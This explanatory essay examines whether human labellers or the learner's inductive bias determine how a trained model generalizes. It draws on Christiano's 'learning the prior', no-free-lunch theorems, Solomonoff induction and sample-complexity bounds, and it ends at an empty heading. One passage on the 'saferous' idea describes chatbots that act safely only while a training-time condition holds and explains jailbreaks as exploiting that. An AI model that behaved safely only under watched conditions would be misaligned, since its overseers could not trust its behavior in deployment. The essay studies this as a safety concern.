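# Do Human Labels Explain How a Trained Model Generalizes? The Role of the Hypothesis Class

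## The claim that all the generalization comes from people

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, engineers give a computer a set of examples with answers attached, and the computer searches for a function that reproduces those answers. The answers often come from people, such as paid workers who name the animal in a photograph or pick the better of two chatbot replies. The trained model then has to handle photographs and replies that nobody has labeled. Researchers call this step from labeled to unlabeled cases generalization.

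People can seem responsible for all of a model's generalization because they gave every answer it was trained on. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) made a similar claim about one particular training setup, writing that the generalization there comes "entirely from human beliefs". Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, and he had a serious reason for the claim. Whether it is true depends heavily on what "entirely" covers.

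### One example and its vocabulary

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes gives the example of someone who wants a program to recognise dog breeds. They have a set of photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The program will be used on a second, unlabelled set, in which some huskies are standing on grass.

A photograph's *label* is the breed name attached to it, and a *labeller* is a person whose answers are used as labels. The *learner* is the whole procedure that turns labelled photographs into a model. It includes the architecture (how the units of a neural network connect), the starting weights (the initial values of the network's adjustable numbers), the optimizer that adjusts the weights, and any training the network had before it was trained on these photographs.

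The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that a learner can return. Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, calls it the model class, and her simplest example is linear regression. Each choice of *a* and *b* in *y = ax + b* gives one straight line, and the class is the set of all such lines. A neural network defines a far larger class in the same way, with each setting of its weights giving one function from images to breed names.

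Such a network might compute a function that answers "husky" for large fluffy dogs that look rather like wolves, or one that answers "husky" for any image with a lot of white pixels in its bottom half. Both do equally well on the first collection, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it return one function rather than another that fits the labels equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defines the term as the structural assumptions about data that any inference from seen to unseen cases needs, because deductive logic alone does not imply any relation between them. One can also write the bias as a *prior over functions*, which is the probability a learner gives to each function before it has seen any labels. A person's prior strongly favours the function that picks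 out wolf-like dogs, since people know that a breed is a property of the animal and not of the ground. Barnes expects that a network's architecture probably does not favour it.

The *training distribution* is the source of the labelled inputs, and the *deployment distribution* is the source of the inputs the model receives in use. In *independent sampling*, or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) sampling, engineers draw both sets of inputs separately from the same source. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the two sources. The move from huskies on snow to a mixture of snow and grass is such a shift, and it makes the white-pixel function dangerous. If the second collection had also shown huskies only on snow, nobody would have noticed anything wrong.

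### Christiano's setup

Christiano starts with a dataset D of past inputs with known answers and a set D\* of new inputs whose answers someone wants. In his forecasting example, D contains forecasts from the last few years, and D\* contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual deep learning method is to fit a network to D and then run it on D\*.

He objects that this method carries a "somewhat strange prior" from D to D\*. Many functions fit D, and details of the optimization determine which one the engineer gets. It may be the network with the smallest sum of squared weights, the one that is easiest to reach by stochastic gradient descent (the standard optimizer, which improves the weights in many small steps), or the one that copes best with dropout, which switches off random units during training. He thinks none of these comes close to what a thoughtful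 person would believe after studying D. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they can generalize in ways that nobody wants, which he had come to regard as a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* summarizes his diagnosis: neural networks use the wrong prior, one that fails to capture our beliefs.

Christiano's remedy is to have people make the step from D to D\*. If both sets are small, no machine learning is needed, because one can hire somebody to study D and then forecast every answer in D\*. If D\* is too large for that but D is still small enough for a person to absorb, he proposes paying people to forecast the answers to many questions chosen at random from D\*, training a network to predict those forecasts, and using the network for the rest of D\*.

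It is of this arrangement that he says the generalization comes entirely from human beliefs and not from the structure of the network. The network never has to leap from old questions to new ones, because its training questions and its deployment questions are independent samples from the same D\*. (His full proposal goes further, to a D so large that no person could read it, with a written body of background assumptions standing in for it.)

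The dog photographs follow the same pattern. Someone studies the labelled collection, works out what a husky looks like, and then labels a random sample of the second collection, which includes huskies on grass. Barnes remarks that people would do roughly this in real life. A network trained on that sample gets pictures of huskies on grass labelled "husky", so the white-pixel function no longer fits its labels. The person's idea of what a breed is has ruled that function out, and the architecture played no part.

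### The two-architecture objection

Readers of the post questioned the word "entirely". ESRogs asked whether the same problem returns indirectly, since the network that predicts human forecasts still has its own strange prior. Christiano answered that you can draw as many samples from D\* as you like, and that neural nets are fine in that case.

Another commenter, wangscarpet, was not satisfied and offered a thought experiment in which two different network architectures are trained on the same human answers to the same questions from D\*. The two models will almost surely disagree on some inputs, "even in expectation", which presumably means that the gap remains after averaging over the randomness in training. Since only the architecture differs, wangscarpet concluded that it isn't fair to say the generalization comes entirely from human beliefs.

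The argument is hard to fault if different architectures do learn different functions from the same labels, and there is experimental support for that premise. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) describes an experiment on a constructed dataset in which more than one feature could separate the classes. One feature needed only a straight boundary, while another needed a curved one. A multi-layer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, always relied on the feature with the straight boundary, but two convolutional networks, a kind designed for images, did not. These models would probably disagree on a new input whose features indicated different classes, and their shared labels could not explain the disagreement.

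Christiano did not answer wangscarpet in the thread. Of his replies to others, the one to Daniel Kokotajlo bears most directly on the objection. Kokotajlo had a different worry, that a model might give a catastrophic answer so rarely that the failure never turns up in training. Christiano agreed that independent sampling gives only a bound on average quality and that rare failures need separate treatment. He then said that in the disputed sentence he "meant generalization from one distribution to another," and that his earlier remark that neural nets are fine had glossed over these issues.

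That clarification concedes wangscarpet's point without giving up the original one. Christiano was comparing two ways of getting from D to D\*. In the usual way, the transfer depends entirely on the network's bias, and nobody knows enough to tell whether its behaviour on D\* is good or bad. In his way, people have already answered questions from D\*, so there is a standard to train and test against. The commenter Nisan described the division of labour more exactly than the post had, saying that humans transfer from D to D\* and the training algorithm generalizes from a representative sample of D\* to the rest of it. So the learner still does some of the generalizing.

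### Three readings of "entirely"

The exchange conflates three claims, which need separate names because the conclusions about them differ. Here *h(x)* is the answer the labeller would give to an input *x*, and *f(x)* is the answer the trained model gives.

On the *average reading*, human beliefs determine the model's answers over D\* up to a small rate of error, so *f(x)* seldom differs from *h(x)* on inputs drawn from D\*, whichever competent learner produced *f*. Two models with different architectures can satisfy this and still disagree with each other, but only on inputs where at least one of them departs from the labeller. If each departs from the labeller on at most 1 per cent of D\*, they can differ from each other on at most 2 per cent. In a collection of a million photographs, the answer could depend on the choice of architecture for up to 20,000.

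The average reading also requires that the network be able to learn what the labellers do, given enough samples. Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, says that with more limited machine learning, a combination of human and model capabilities will determine the generalization. Even when the network meets this requirement, the learner affects how many labels it takes to reach a given error rate and which inputs it still gets wrong.

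The much stronger *every-input reading* holds that human beliefs fix *f(x)* for every *x*, so changing the learner would change no answer. The two-architecture objection refutes this reading, but Christiano does not hold it. In a later comment, ViktoriaMalyasova asked him whether an image classifier trained by his method would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. He replied that it would, because the method only aims to distil the human overseer's judgements, and existing image classifiers already do that and are still vulnerable. A person will normally give the original and the altered picture the same label, so if the model labels them differently, its label for the altered picture did not come from the person.

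Christiano meant the *new-distribution reading*, that people's beliefs decide how the answers carry over when the inputs come from a different source than the old data. This is right, or very nearly so, for the step from D to D\*, because people took that step themselves before any network was involved. A labeller who has only ever seen huskies on snow writes "husky" under a photograph of one on a lawn, and the network learns from that label.

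But the claim holds only for inputs like those that were sampled. If users start sending in pictures from night-vision cameras a year later, which no labeller has seen, the network has to extrapolate, and its own inductive bias again determines how it does so. Christiano grants this too. He wrote that in the real world the distribution will change between training and deployment, and that his aim was to reduce the difficulty to that ordinary problem of robustness. A deployed model will normally meet some such drift, so "entirely" is accurate only while D\* still matches the inputs the model receives.

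### A set of functions, and a ranking within it

The two-architecture objection shows that the learner contributes something, but not what. A natural guess is that the two networks have different hypothesis classes, so each can compute functions the other cannot. For small models, this often fully explains the learner's contribution. For example, a learner limited to straight lines will return a straight line whatever the labels are.

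For large networks the guess explains little. A theorem that Cotra describes says that a sufficiently large neural network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another, given the right weights. The class then contains the wolf-like-dog function and the white-pixel function. It also contains a function that matches the labeller on every training photograph and answers "poodle" for everything else. (The theorem says only that suitable weights exist. Whether gradient descent would ever find them is another matter, as Cotra points out, so the set of functions a network can represent may be larger than the set its training can actually return.)

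Experiments support the same conclusion. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a well-known 2016 finding by Zhang and colleagues that convolutional networks could fit images with random labels, yet the same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real. A hypothesis class that can fit random labels rules out almost nothing, so what it rules out cannot explain why the network generalizes well from real ones.

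Wilson therefore divides inductive bias into restriction bias, which removes functions from the set, and soft bias, which keeps them but ranks them. Under a soft bias, the learner prefers a higher-ranked function to a lower-ranked one that fits the data equally well. His running example is a polynomial with many terms, *f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …*. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty, the sum of *γʲwⱼ²* over all terms *j*. Because *γ* is greater than 1, the penalty is heavier on the coefficients of higher powers of *x*. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the straight line has the lowest penalty, so the learner returns it. The learner can still return a wigglier curve if a straight line fits the data poorly.

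A prior over functions covers both forms. It gives probability zero to functions outside the hypothesis class and may give very different probabilities to those inside it. The "strange prior" in Christiano's post is mostly of the second form, because having small weights, being easy for gradient descent to find and being robust to dropout are all criteria for ranking networks that fit D.

So two learners can have the same hypothesis class and still produce different models from the same labels. Wilson gives a small example, fitting three regression problems with a 2nd-order polynomial, a plain 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with the order of the term. The two 15th-order polynomials can represent the same curves. On all three problems, across training sets of different sizes, the one with the penalty predicted new points at least as well as both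 of the other models.

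## Why labels alone do not settle unseen cases

Wilson's penalty on higher-order terms is a preference that no labeller supplied. If a learner had no such preferences, only the labellers' answers could affect the model, which might make the learner seem more faithful to them, but it would have no basis for any answer on an input that nobody has labelled. One can prove this by counting.

### Counting the functions that fit

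Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible labels, and people have labelled *m* of the inputs. A function from inputs to labels assigns one label to each input. To fit the human labels, it must match them on the *m* labelled inputs, but it can assign any of the *k* labels to each of the other *n − m* inputs. So *kⁿ⁻ᵐ* functions fit.

For any one unlabelled input, such as a photograph of a dog on a lawn, *kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹* of those functions assign the label "husky", because fixing that label leaves *n − m − 1* other unlabelled inputs free to take any label. The same number assign "poodle", or any other breed. At each unlabelled input, the functions that fit therefore split into *k* equal groups, one for each possible label, so there is no majority for a learner to follow.

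Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not. Each of the eight kinds of bowl is either tasty or not. After someone has tried six kinds, four functions still fit the results, one for each way of labeling the last two. Whatever a learner guesses about those two, both guesses are right under one function, exactly one is right under two functions, and both are wrong under the fourth. Trying a seventh kind would leave two functions, which disagree about the eighth.

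### Two small classes that disagree

Ebtekar and colleagues work through a larger case, in which the inputs and labels are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Someone observes that 4 has the label 4, 8 has the label 8 and 11 has the label 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit these observations. Each of the 19 possible labels for 0 is given by about 15 quintillion of them.

The functions *f₁(x) = x* and *f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)* both fit the observed labels but give different labels at 0. The arithmetic wraps round at 19, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets in *f₂* is zero, so *f₂(x) = x*. At 0, *f₁* gives 0, which most people would guess, but the product of the brackets in *f₂* is −352, which wraps round to 9.

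Preferring a small class does not rule out *f₂*, because it belongs to a class as small as that of the straight lines. It is one of 130,321 cubic functions in this arithmetic, and with so many, some will fit three points by luck. But it is also one of the 361 functions of the form *x³ − 4x² + ax + b*, and there are 361 straight lines too. Learning theory recommends small classes because a function from a small class that does well on its training data will probably do about as well on fresh data from the same source. Yet exactly one function in each class of 361 fits the observations, and a learner restricted to straight lines answers 0, while a learner restricted to the other class answers 9. In both classes, two observations determine the function and the third agrees with it, so each function seems to have passed a test.

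Ebtekar and colleagues admit that their second class may feel like cheating, since they took its leading terms from *f₂*, which they had built to match the observations. A scientist who picked a class this way would deserve no credit for the fit. But a learner that had started with the same class could not be accused of cheating, and neither the labels nor the sizes of the classes would count against it. If the true function is *f₁*, the straight lines do well and the other class does badly, and if it is *f₂*, the reverse holds. Preferring polynomials of low degree is not a safe general rule either. For example, the function that is 0 up to 9 and 10 from there on is easy to describe, but no straight line comes close to it.

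The VC dimension, the standard measure of a class's flexibility for yes-or-no labels, does not help settle unseen cases either. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose every function in a class of husky detectors has its answers reversed on photographs with grass in them. Patterns that differed before still differ, so the number of patterns on any group of photographs stays the same, and the VC dimension does not change. But a function that recognised huskies everywhere now answers no when they are on grass. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that any fixed set of reversals preserves the VC dimension.

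The labels still matter, although they cannot distinguish among the functions that agree with them. The three observations rule out all but one in 6,859 of the functions that were possible at the start. Before them, a learner restricted to straight lines could have given any answer at 0. If the observed labels had been 5, 9 and 12, the same learner would have returned *x + 1* and answered 1.

### Hume, Goodman and Mitchell

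The philosopher David Hume raised the general problem in the eighteenth century. There is no contradiction in supposing that the future will be unlike the past, so logic alone cannot show that the two will be alike. Experience cannot show this either. To argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has is to assume the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald match results like the counting proof to the part of Hume's argument about logic.

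In the 1950s Nelson Goodman added that even if the future resembles the past, we still have to know in which respects. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after that date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. The pair *f₁* and *f₂* is a numerical version of the same puzzle.

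Ebtekar and colleagues apply it to AI safety. Suppose engineers train a chatbot on responses that people have judged safe, and let *E* be some condition that holds throughout training but sometimes fails in use. They define "saferous" to mean safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is then also saferous, so the labels fit both descriptions. They argue that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to do what its training discouraged) work by introducing such an *E*. Training is not necessarily as likely to produce a saferous chatbot as a safe one, because that depends on the learner's bias, which the example doesn't describe.

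In machine learning, the argument goes back to a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell. He defined bias as anything other than "strict consistency with the instances" that leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in KDnuggets' *Is Bias in Machine Learning all Bad?* (2019), the "inductive leap" to new situations seems possible only under certain biases.

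An algorithm called Candidate-Elimination keeps every hypothesis in its class that fits the examples so far, and it can classify a new case with confidence when they all give the same classification. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on concept learning, traces its ability to generalize to an implicit assumption that the thing to learn is a conjunction, a list of required features such as "hot and bright". Suppose that a hot, bright, reeking bowl of oatmeal and a cold, bright, odourless one both turned out tasty. Only two conjunctions cover both bowls: "bright", and the empty list, which counts every bowl as tasty. Both classify the two untried bright bowls as tasty, so the algorithm can too. There are 28 conjunctions for these bowls, including the rule that no bowl is tasty, out of 256 possible functions. If the algorithm had to consider all 256, half of the functions that fit the examples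 would classify any given untried bowl as tasty and half would not.

### Wolpert's theorem and its average

In 1996, David Wolpert turned the counting argument into a claim about performance. He considered a learner's error on the inputs left out of its labelled set, averaged over all possible true functions with equal weight. With two possible labels, this average is 1/2 for every learner and every labelled set that leaves some inputs out, because any answer the learner gives at an unlabelled input is wrong for half of the functions that fit the labels.

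People call this a no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with a learner that predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is true of the learner that expects more of the same, the one that expects the opposite, and the one that always predicts "tasty".

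Most of learning theory counts error over all inputs, but Wolpert counts it only on unlabelled ones. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that this excludes from the measurement the learner's ability to reproduce its training set, which is not usually of interest.

The theorem has a strange consequence for cross-validation, in which engineers hold back part of the labelled data and choose whichever method predicts that part best. On Wolpert's average, choosing the method that predicts it worst would work equally well on unseen cases.

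The result depends heavily on giving every function the same weight. This treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, unconnected with anything observed so far, so it is unsurprising that all learners tie. Rao and colleagues, whose 1995 critique Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, described such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert defended equal weights by arguing that unequal weights could as easily favour one learner as another, so the uniform case is the average one, and anyone who prefers a particular method must show that the true weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right to reply that this only moves the assumption of equal weights up a level, from functions to ways of weighting functions, and that Wolpert has given no reason for it there either.

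Wolpert wrote in the 1996 paper that some learners do better than others on the problems people actually face, and he attributed the differences to real problems not being uniformly distributed. The theorem gives no reason to expect a random guesser to match a trained network on photographs of dogs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker result that does not rely on an average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Once the learner has returned a function, we can choose a true function that matches the labels and differs from the returned one on every other input. The learner is then wrong on every unlabelled input, while another learner that always returns the true function makes no mistakes. No learner does well in every situation, so one that does well on unseen photographs must have a bias that suits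 them, and the labels on the seen photographs did not supply that bias.

### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

Perhaps the learner could get its bias from experience. If certain kinds of function keep turning out to be right on earlier problems, a learner can come to favour them. Researchers call this meta-learning.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting proof also applies here, even when the learner sees the complete correct function for every task it has met. The proof treats each task's number as the input and the whole correct function as its label. There are *K = kⁿ* functions that could be correct for any one task. If the learner has seen *s* of *T* tasks, *Kᵀ⁻ˢ* sequences of functions fit its experience, and they are split evenly among the *K* possible functions for the next task. So even if *f(x) = x* had been correct on a thousand tasks in a row, *f₂* would come next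 in as many of the fitting sequences as *f(x) = x* would.

Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a toy version of evolution. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day, all the creatures receive the same number, and only those whose function returns that number survive. The numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population was a uniform sample of all functions, only one creature in 6,859 survives these three days, yet the survivors do no better than chance on day four, when 18 in 19 of them die. The outcome changes if creatures that compute simple functions were more common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think the second case is closer to real biology, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines.

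The same regress appears outside machine learning. According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), any procedure for deciding whether a formal method suits a problem must itself be chosen. The paper accepts that the no-free-lunch theorems no longer apply under reasonable assumptions about the functions involved, but argues that the regress remains.

The regress limits what anyone can prove, but it doesn't stop meta-learning from working. If past and future tasks share some structure, a learner that has picked up that structure will do better on the next task, even though no one can prove from the past tasks alone that future tasks will share it. People are in the same position. A labeller who calls the dog on the lawn a husky relies on habits of mind that come from evolution, schooling and a lifetime of looking at animals. When Christiano has people generalize from old questions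 to new ones, they still need a bias to do it. There may be good reasons to trust the labeller's bias more than a network's, but the old labels did not determine it.

### Supplying the assumption as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the sceptical reading of these theorems rests on a mistaken view of learning algorithms. The theorems concern algorithms that take only data and return a conclusion. Many standard algorithms also need what Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a model, which here means a hypothesis class or a prior over functions. For example, empirical risk minimization searches a hypothesis class for the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled data, and someone has to specify that class first. Bayesian learning likewise requires a prior.

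The idea comes from philosophers who take a local view of induction. Hume supposed that all inductive reasoning rests on one principle, that nature is uniform. Elliott Sober replied that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A breed classifier might rely on the assumption that breed doesn't depend on the background, but an inference about oatmeal wouldn't need that assumption.

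On this view, one can justify an algorithm relative to the model it is given. If the class is small and the data are independent samples, empirical risk minimization will probably come close to the best function in the class, whereas choosing the function with the most mistakes has no such guarantee. Someone whose prior expresses their beliefs must also consider the Bayesian answer the best available. So there can be good reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, even though no algorithm works in every possible world.

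This answers the charge that learning theory is impossible, but the justification is conditional on the choice of class. In the 19-number example, empirical risk minimization gives 0 with the straight lines and 9 with the other small class, and both answers have the same kind of support. The choice of class still needs defending, and the defence will rest on further assumptions, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. It also matters that an engineer usually makes this choice and that the labellers may never hear of it.

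The account fits large neural networks less well. Their bias lies mostly in how training ranks the functions, not in the class the engineer specifies, and perhaps nobody has written that ranking down.

### Favouring what is already within reach

A more ambitious reply is to look for one bias that would be reasonable everywhere. The best-known candidate is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It starts from a universal computer (one that can run any program) running a program made of random bits. A particular program *n* bits long comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs get far more weight than long ones. To predict what follows a sequence of data, the method takes the programs whose output begins with that sequence and averages their predictions by weight. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever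 produce more output, but it serves as an ideal.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts a "natural" universal computer with a "gruesome" one. On the natural computer, a string of zeros is simpler than a string that begins with zeros and then switches to ones, while on the gruesome computer the reverse is true. Without a reason to prefer the natural computer, Solomonoff's method gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves more generally that any finite set of hypotheses that fit a finite amount of data can be ranked in any order by choosing a suitable language.

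Defenders' first reply is that the choice matters less as data accumulate. An interpreter lets any universal language run programs written in another, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, and the predictions eventually converge. But an interpreter of only 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and people need predictions after a finite amount of data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this kind of invariance falls far short of two computers making the same predictions.

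The other reply is to pick a sensible language. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest the assembly language of an ordinary processor, which they consider rather unbiased. In practice, this excludes languages rigged to make a favourite hypothesis short. It is less clear why a processor designed by people should provide a neutral measure of simplicity, and Muhlstein argues that any language looks simplest when it is the standard.

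Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and propose measuring it relative to the information the predictor already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with internet access can specify it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. Similarly, they count a prediction method as accessible if a short program can produce it using everything already available, including stored data, existing software and known programming languages. They then run Solomonoff induction on a universal computer that can look up all of this.

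The resulting guarantee compares this ideal predictor with any rival. They score predictions by log loss, the sum of log(1/*p*) over the data, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to each symbol that occurred. Up to a constant, the ideal predictor's loss exceeds the rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the ideal predictor lacks. A rival with the test answers built in could easily achieve a lower loss, but nobody can write one without already knowing the answers. They also prove that no short program can be relied on to create such information, even if it uses random numbers.

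This gives a reason to prefer *f₁* in the 19-number example. Anyone can write a program that settles on *f₁* after seeing that 4 has the label 4. A program that settles on *f₂* before seeing all three observations would need equivalent information built into it. A creature with *f₂* stored in its memory could reasonably have a different preference.

The proposal makes the choice of language much less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the basic computer that looks things up. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people could agree on one that keeps the constants small. The bound also covers only log loss and can fail when error is measured by counting mistakes. Most importantly, it guarantees only that no realistic rival will do much better, so every realistic predictor could still do badly. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their ideal predictor will be accurate.

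They do suggest a helpful way to think about cases like the huskies on snow. Their example is a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by detecting water in the background. If the ideal predictor would avoid this mistake with the same information, a better learner might avoid it too, without new labels. If the ideal predictor would make the same mistake, a better algorithm won't help, and the engineers must supply whatever leads people to judge by the bird. Nobody can run the ideal predictor to check. But a person who has seen only the snowy photographs already expects a husky to remain a husky on grass, and must have learned or inherited that expectation before seeing them.

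## What labelling a random sample of deployment cases guarantees

In Christiano's arrangement, people label a random sample of D\*, the pool of questions the model will face in use. Their labels are logically compatible with any answers to the unlabelled questions. But a function that often disagrees with the labeller on D\* will probably disagree on some of the sampled questions, which rules it out. A short calculation shows how many labels are needed to rely on this.

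### How random sampling exposes bad functions

Suppose engineers draw *m* photographs independently from D\* and the labeller names the breed in each. The hypothesis class *H* contains finitely many functions, |*H*| in total, and one of them gives the labeller's answer on every photograph in D\*. The learner may return any function in *H* that fits all *m* labels. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives how large *m* must be.

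Call a function bad if it differs from the labeller on more than a fraction *ε* of D\*. A bad function matches the labeller on one random photograph with probability less than 1 − *ε*. Because the draws are independent, it matches on all *m* with probability less than (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−*εm*), or *e* to the power −*εm*. There are at most |*H*| bad functions, and the chance that at least one of them fits every label is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |*H*| exp(−*εm*). To keep this chance down to some small number *δ*, the engineers need

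*m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε*

With that many labels, the probability is at least 1 − *δ* that every function in *H* that fits them agrees with the labeller on at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of D\*.

For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 10³⁰), with *ε* and *δ* both set to 0.01, ln|*H*| is 69.3 and ln(1/*δ*) is 4.6. Their sum divided by *ε* is about 7,392 labels. A class a million times larger needs only about 1,382 more, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the class's size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in bits, where replacing a specialist's class with a general one a million times larger adds only about 20 to the class-size term.

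The guarantee covers every function that fits, so it holds however the learner chooses among them. The learner could return the network with the smallest weights, the first one it finds, or one at random. The ranking that mattered so much in the earlier examples does not affect this bound.

The choice of class still matters. Suppose D\* contains a million photographs, the labels are yes or no, and *H* contains every possible function. Then |*H*| is 2 to the power of a million, and the formula requires about 69 million labels, far more than there are photographs. Random sampling also doesn't remove the no-free-lunch problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if any learner of yes-or-no labels receives fewer labels than half the number of possible inputs, then for some labeller and some source of inputs, it has at least a 1 in 7 chance of returning a function that is wrong on at least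 an eighth of cases.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe independent sampling as a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, which recalls Hume's problem of induction. In Christiano's arrangement, the engineers can make much of this assumption true themselves. If D\* is a fixed collection and they choose the photographs with a random number generator, the sample represents the collection no matter how irregular the world is. They need the assumption only when they use the model outside the collection.

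### Classes with infinitely many functions

Many classes are infinite, which makes ln|*H*| infinite. Suppose the labeller calls a dog small if it weighs less than some fixed amount, and the class contains every rule of that form. There is one rule for each possible weight, so the formula gives no finite answer.

Yet this class is easy to learn. Suppose a band of weights just below the labeller's cutoff contains a fraction *ε* of all dogs, and a band just above it contains the same fraction. If the sample includes a dog from each band, any cutoff that fits the labels must lie between those two dogs, so it misclassifies at most *ε* of all dogs. The chance that none of *m* random dogs falls in a given band is at most exp(−*εm*), so *m ≥ ln(2/δ)/ε* keeps the chance of missing either band to at most *δ*. With *ε* and *δ* at 0.01, 530 labels are enough.

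This class is easy to learn because its VC dimension is small. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of yes and no. The weight rules can label any single dog small or not small, but no rule labels the heavier of two dogs small and the lighter one not small, so their VC dimension is 1. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that, for yes-or-no labels, a class is learnable from independent samples from any source exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, which therefore replaces ln|*H*|.

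### When no function in the class matches the labeller

So far the class has contained a function that agrees with the labeller. Suppose instead that the labeller judges a dog's size by its weight and height, while the learner can only return rules that use weight. Every function in the class will then disagree with the labeller on some dogs.

The *approximation error* is the error rate of the best function in the class. The *estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a function using a finite sample. If the best weight rule differs from the labeller on 8 per cent of dogs and the learner returns one that differs on 9 per cent, the approximation error is 8 percentage points and the estimation error is 1 percentage point. More labels can remove only the estimation error. A larger class might reduce the approximation error, but it would usually need more labels to keep the estimation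 error down.

A guarantee also requires far more labels here, because the learner can no longer discard a function at its first mistake. For a finite class, the standard sufficient number of labels becomes 2 ln(2|*H*|/*δ*)/*ε*². With 2¹⁰⁰ functions and the same *ε* and *δ*, that is about 1.49 million labels, roughly 200 times as many as before. With this many labels, every function's error rate on the sample is probably close to its error rate on D\*. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, training errors will therefore probably reveal a badly chosen class. For example, if no function in the class recognises huskies on grass, the engineers will see the learner make mistakes on the labelled photographs of huskies on grass.

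As the number of labels grows without limit, the estimation error shrinks to zero and only the approximation error remains, provided the class has a finite VC dimension and the learner finds the function with the fewest mistakes. If two learners meet these conditions and their classes both contain a function that matches the labeller on D\*, they will end up giving the same answers, except perhaps on inputs that D\* has no chance of producing. But a learner restricted to weight rules will stay at 8 per cent error no matter how many dogs people label, while one that can also use height may get to zero.

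Christiano's remark that neural nets are fine with independent samples therefore depends on whether networks can represent what the labeller does and whether training finds it. The first is plausible for large networks, and the second is an empirical question. The labeller also has to be consistent, because no function can match someone who calls the same dog small on Monday and not small on Tuesday.

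### How far two architectures can differ

With finitely many labels, wangscarpet's two architectures may still disagree, but on a fraction of D\* no larger than the sum of their error rates, or 2*ε* if each is at most *ε*. If each architecture has a class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions that includes the labeller's, 7,392 labels give at least a 98 per cent chance that both error rates are at most 1 per cent, in which case the models agree on at least 98 per cent of D\*.

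The two models reach the full 2 per cent only if they never make a mistake on the same photograph. One model might fail on huskies photographed at night and the other on husky puppies. Both learners received the same labels, so the difference between their mistakes comes from the learners. The bound limits the number of such mistakes, but the owner of a husky puppy can't use it to tell whether their dog's photograph is misclassified.

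Engineers can use the same inequality to test models without any labels, by counting how often two models disagree. If two models disagree on 5 per cent of D\*, at least one of them differs from the labeller on 2.5 per cent or more. Agreement is less informative, since both models could be making the same mistakes. It is reassuring only if the error rate of one model is already known. The other's error rate is then at most that rate plus the rate of disagreement. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use this inequality in *Bound to Disagree* to derive guarantees for neural networks.

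### Guarantees for large networks

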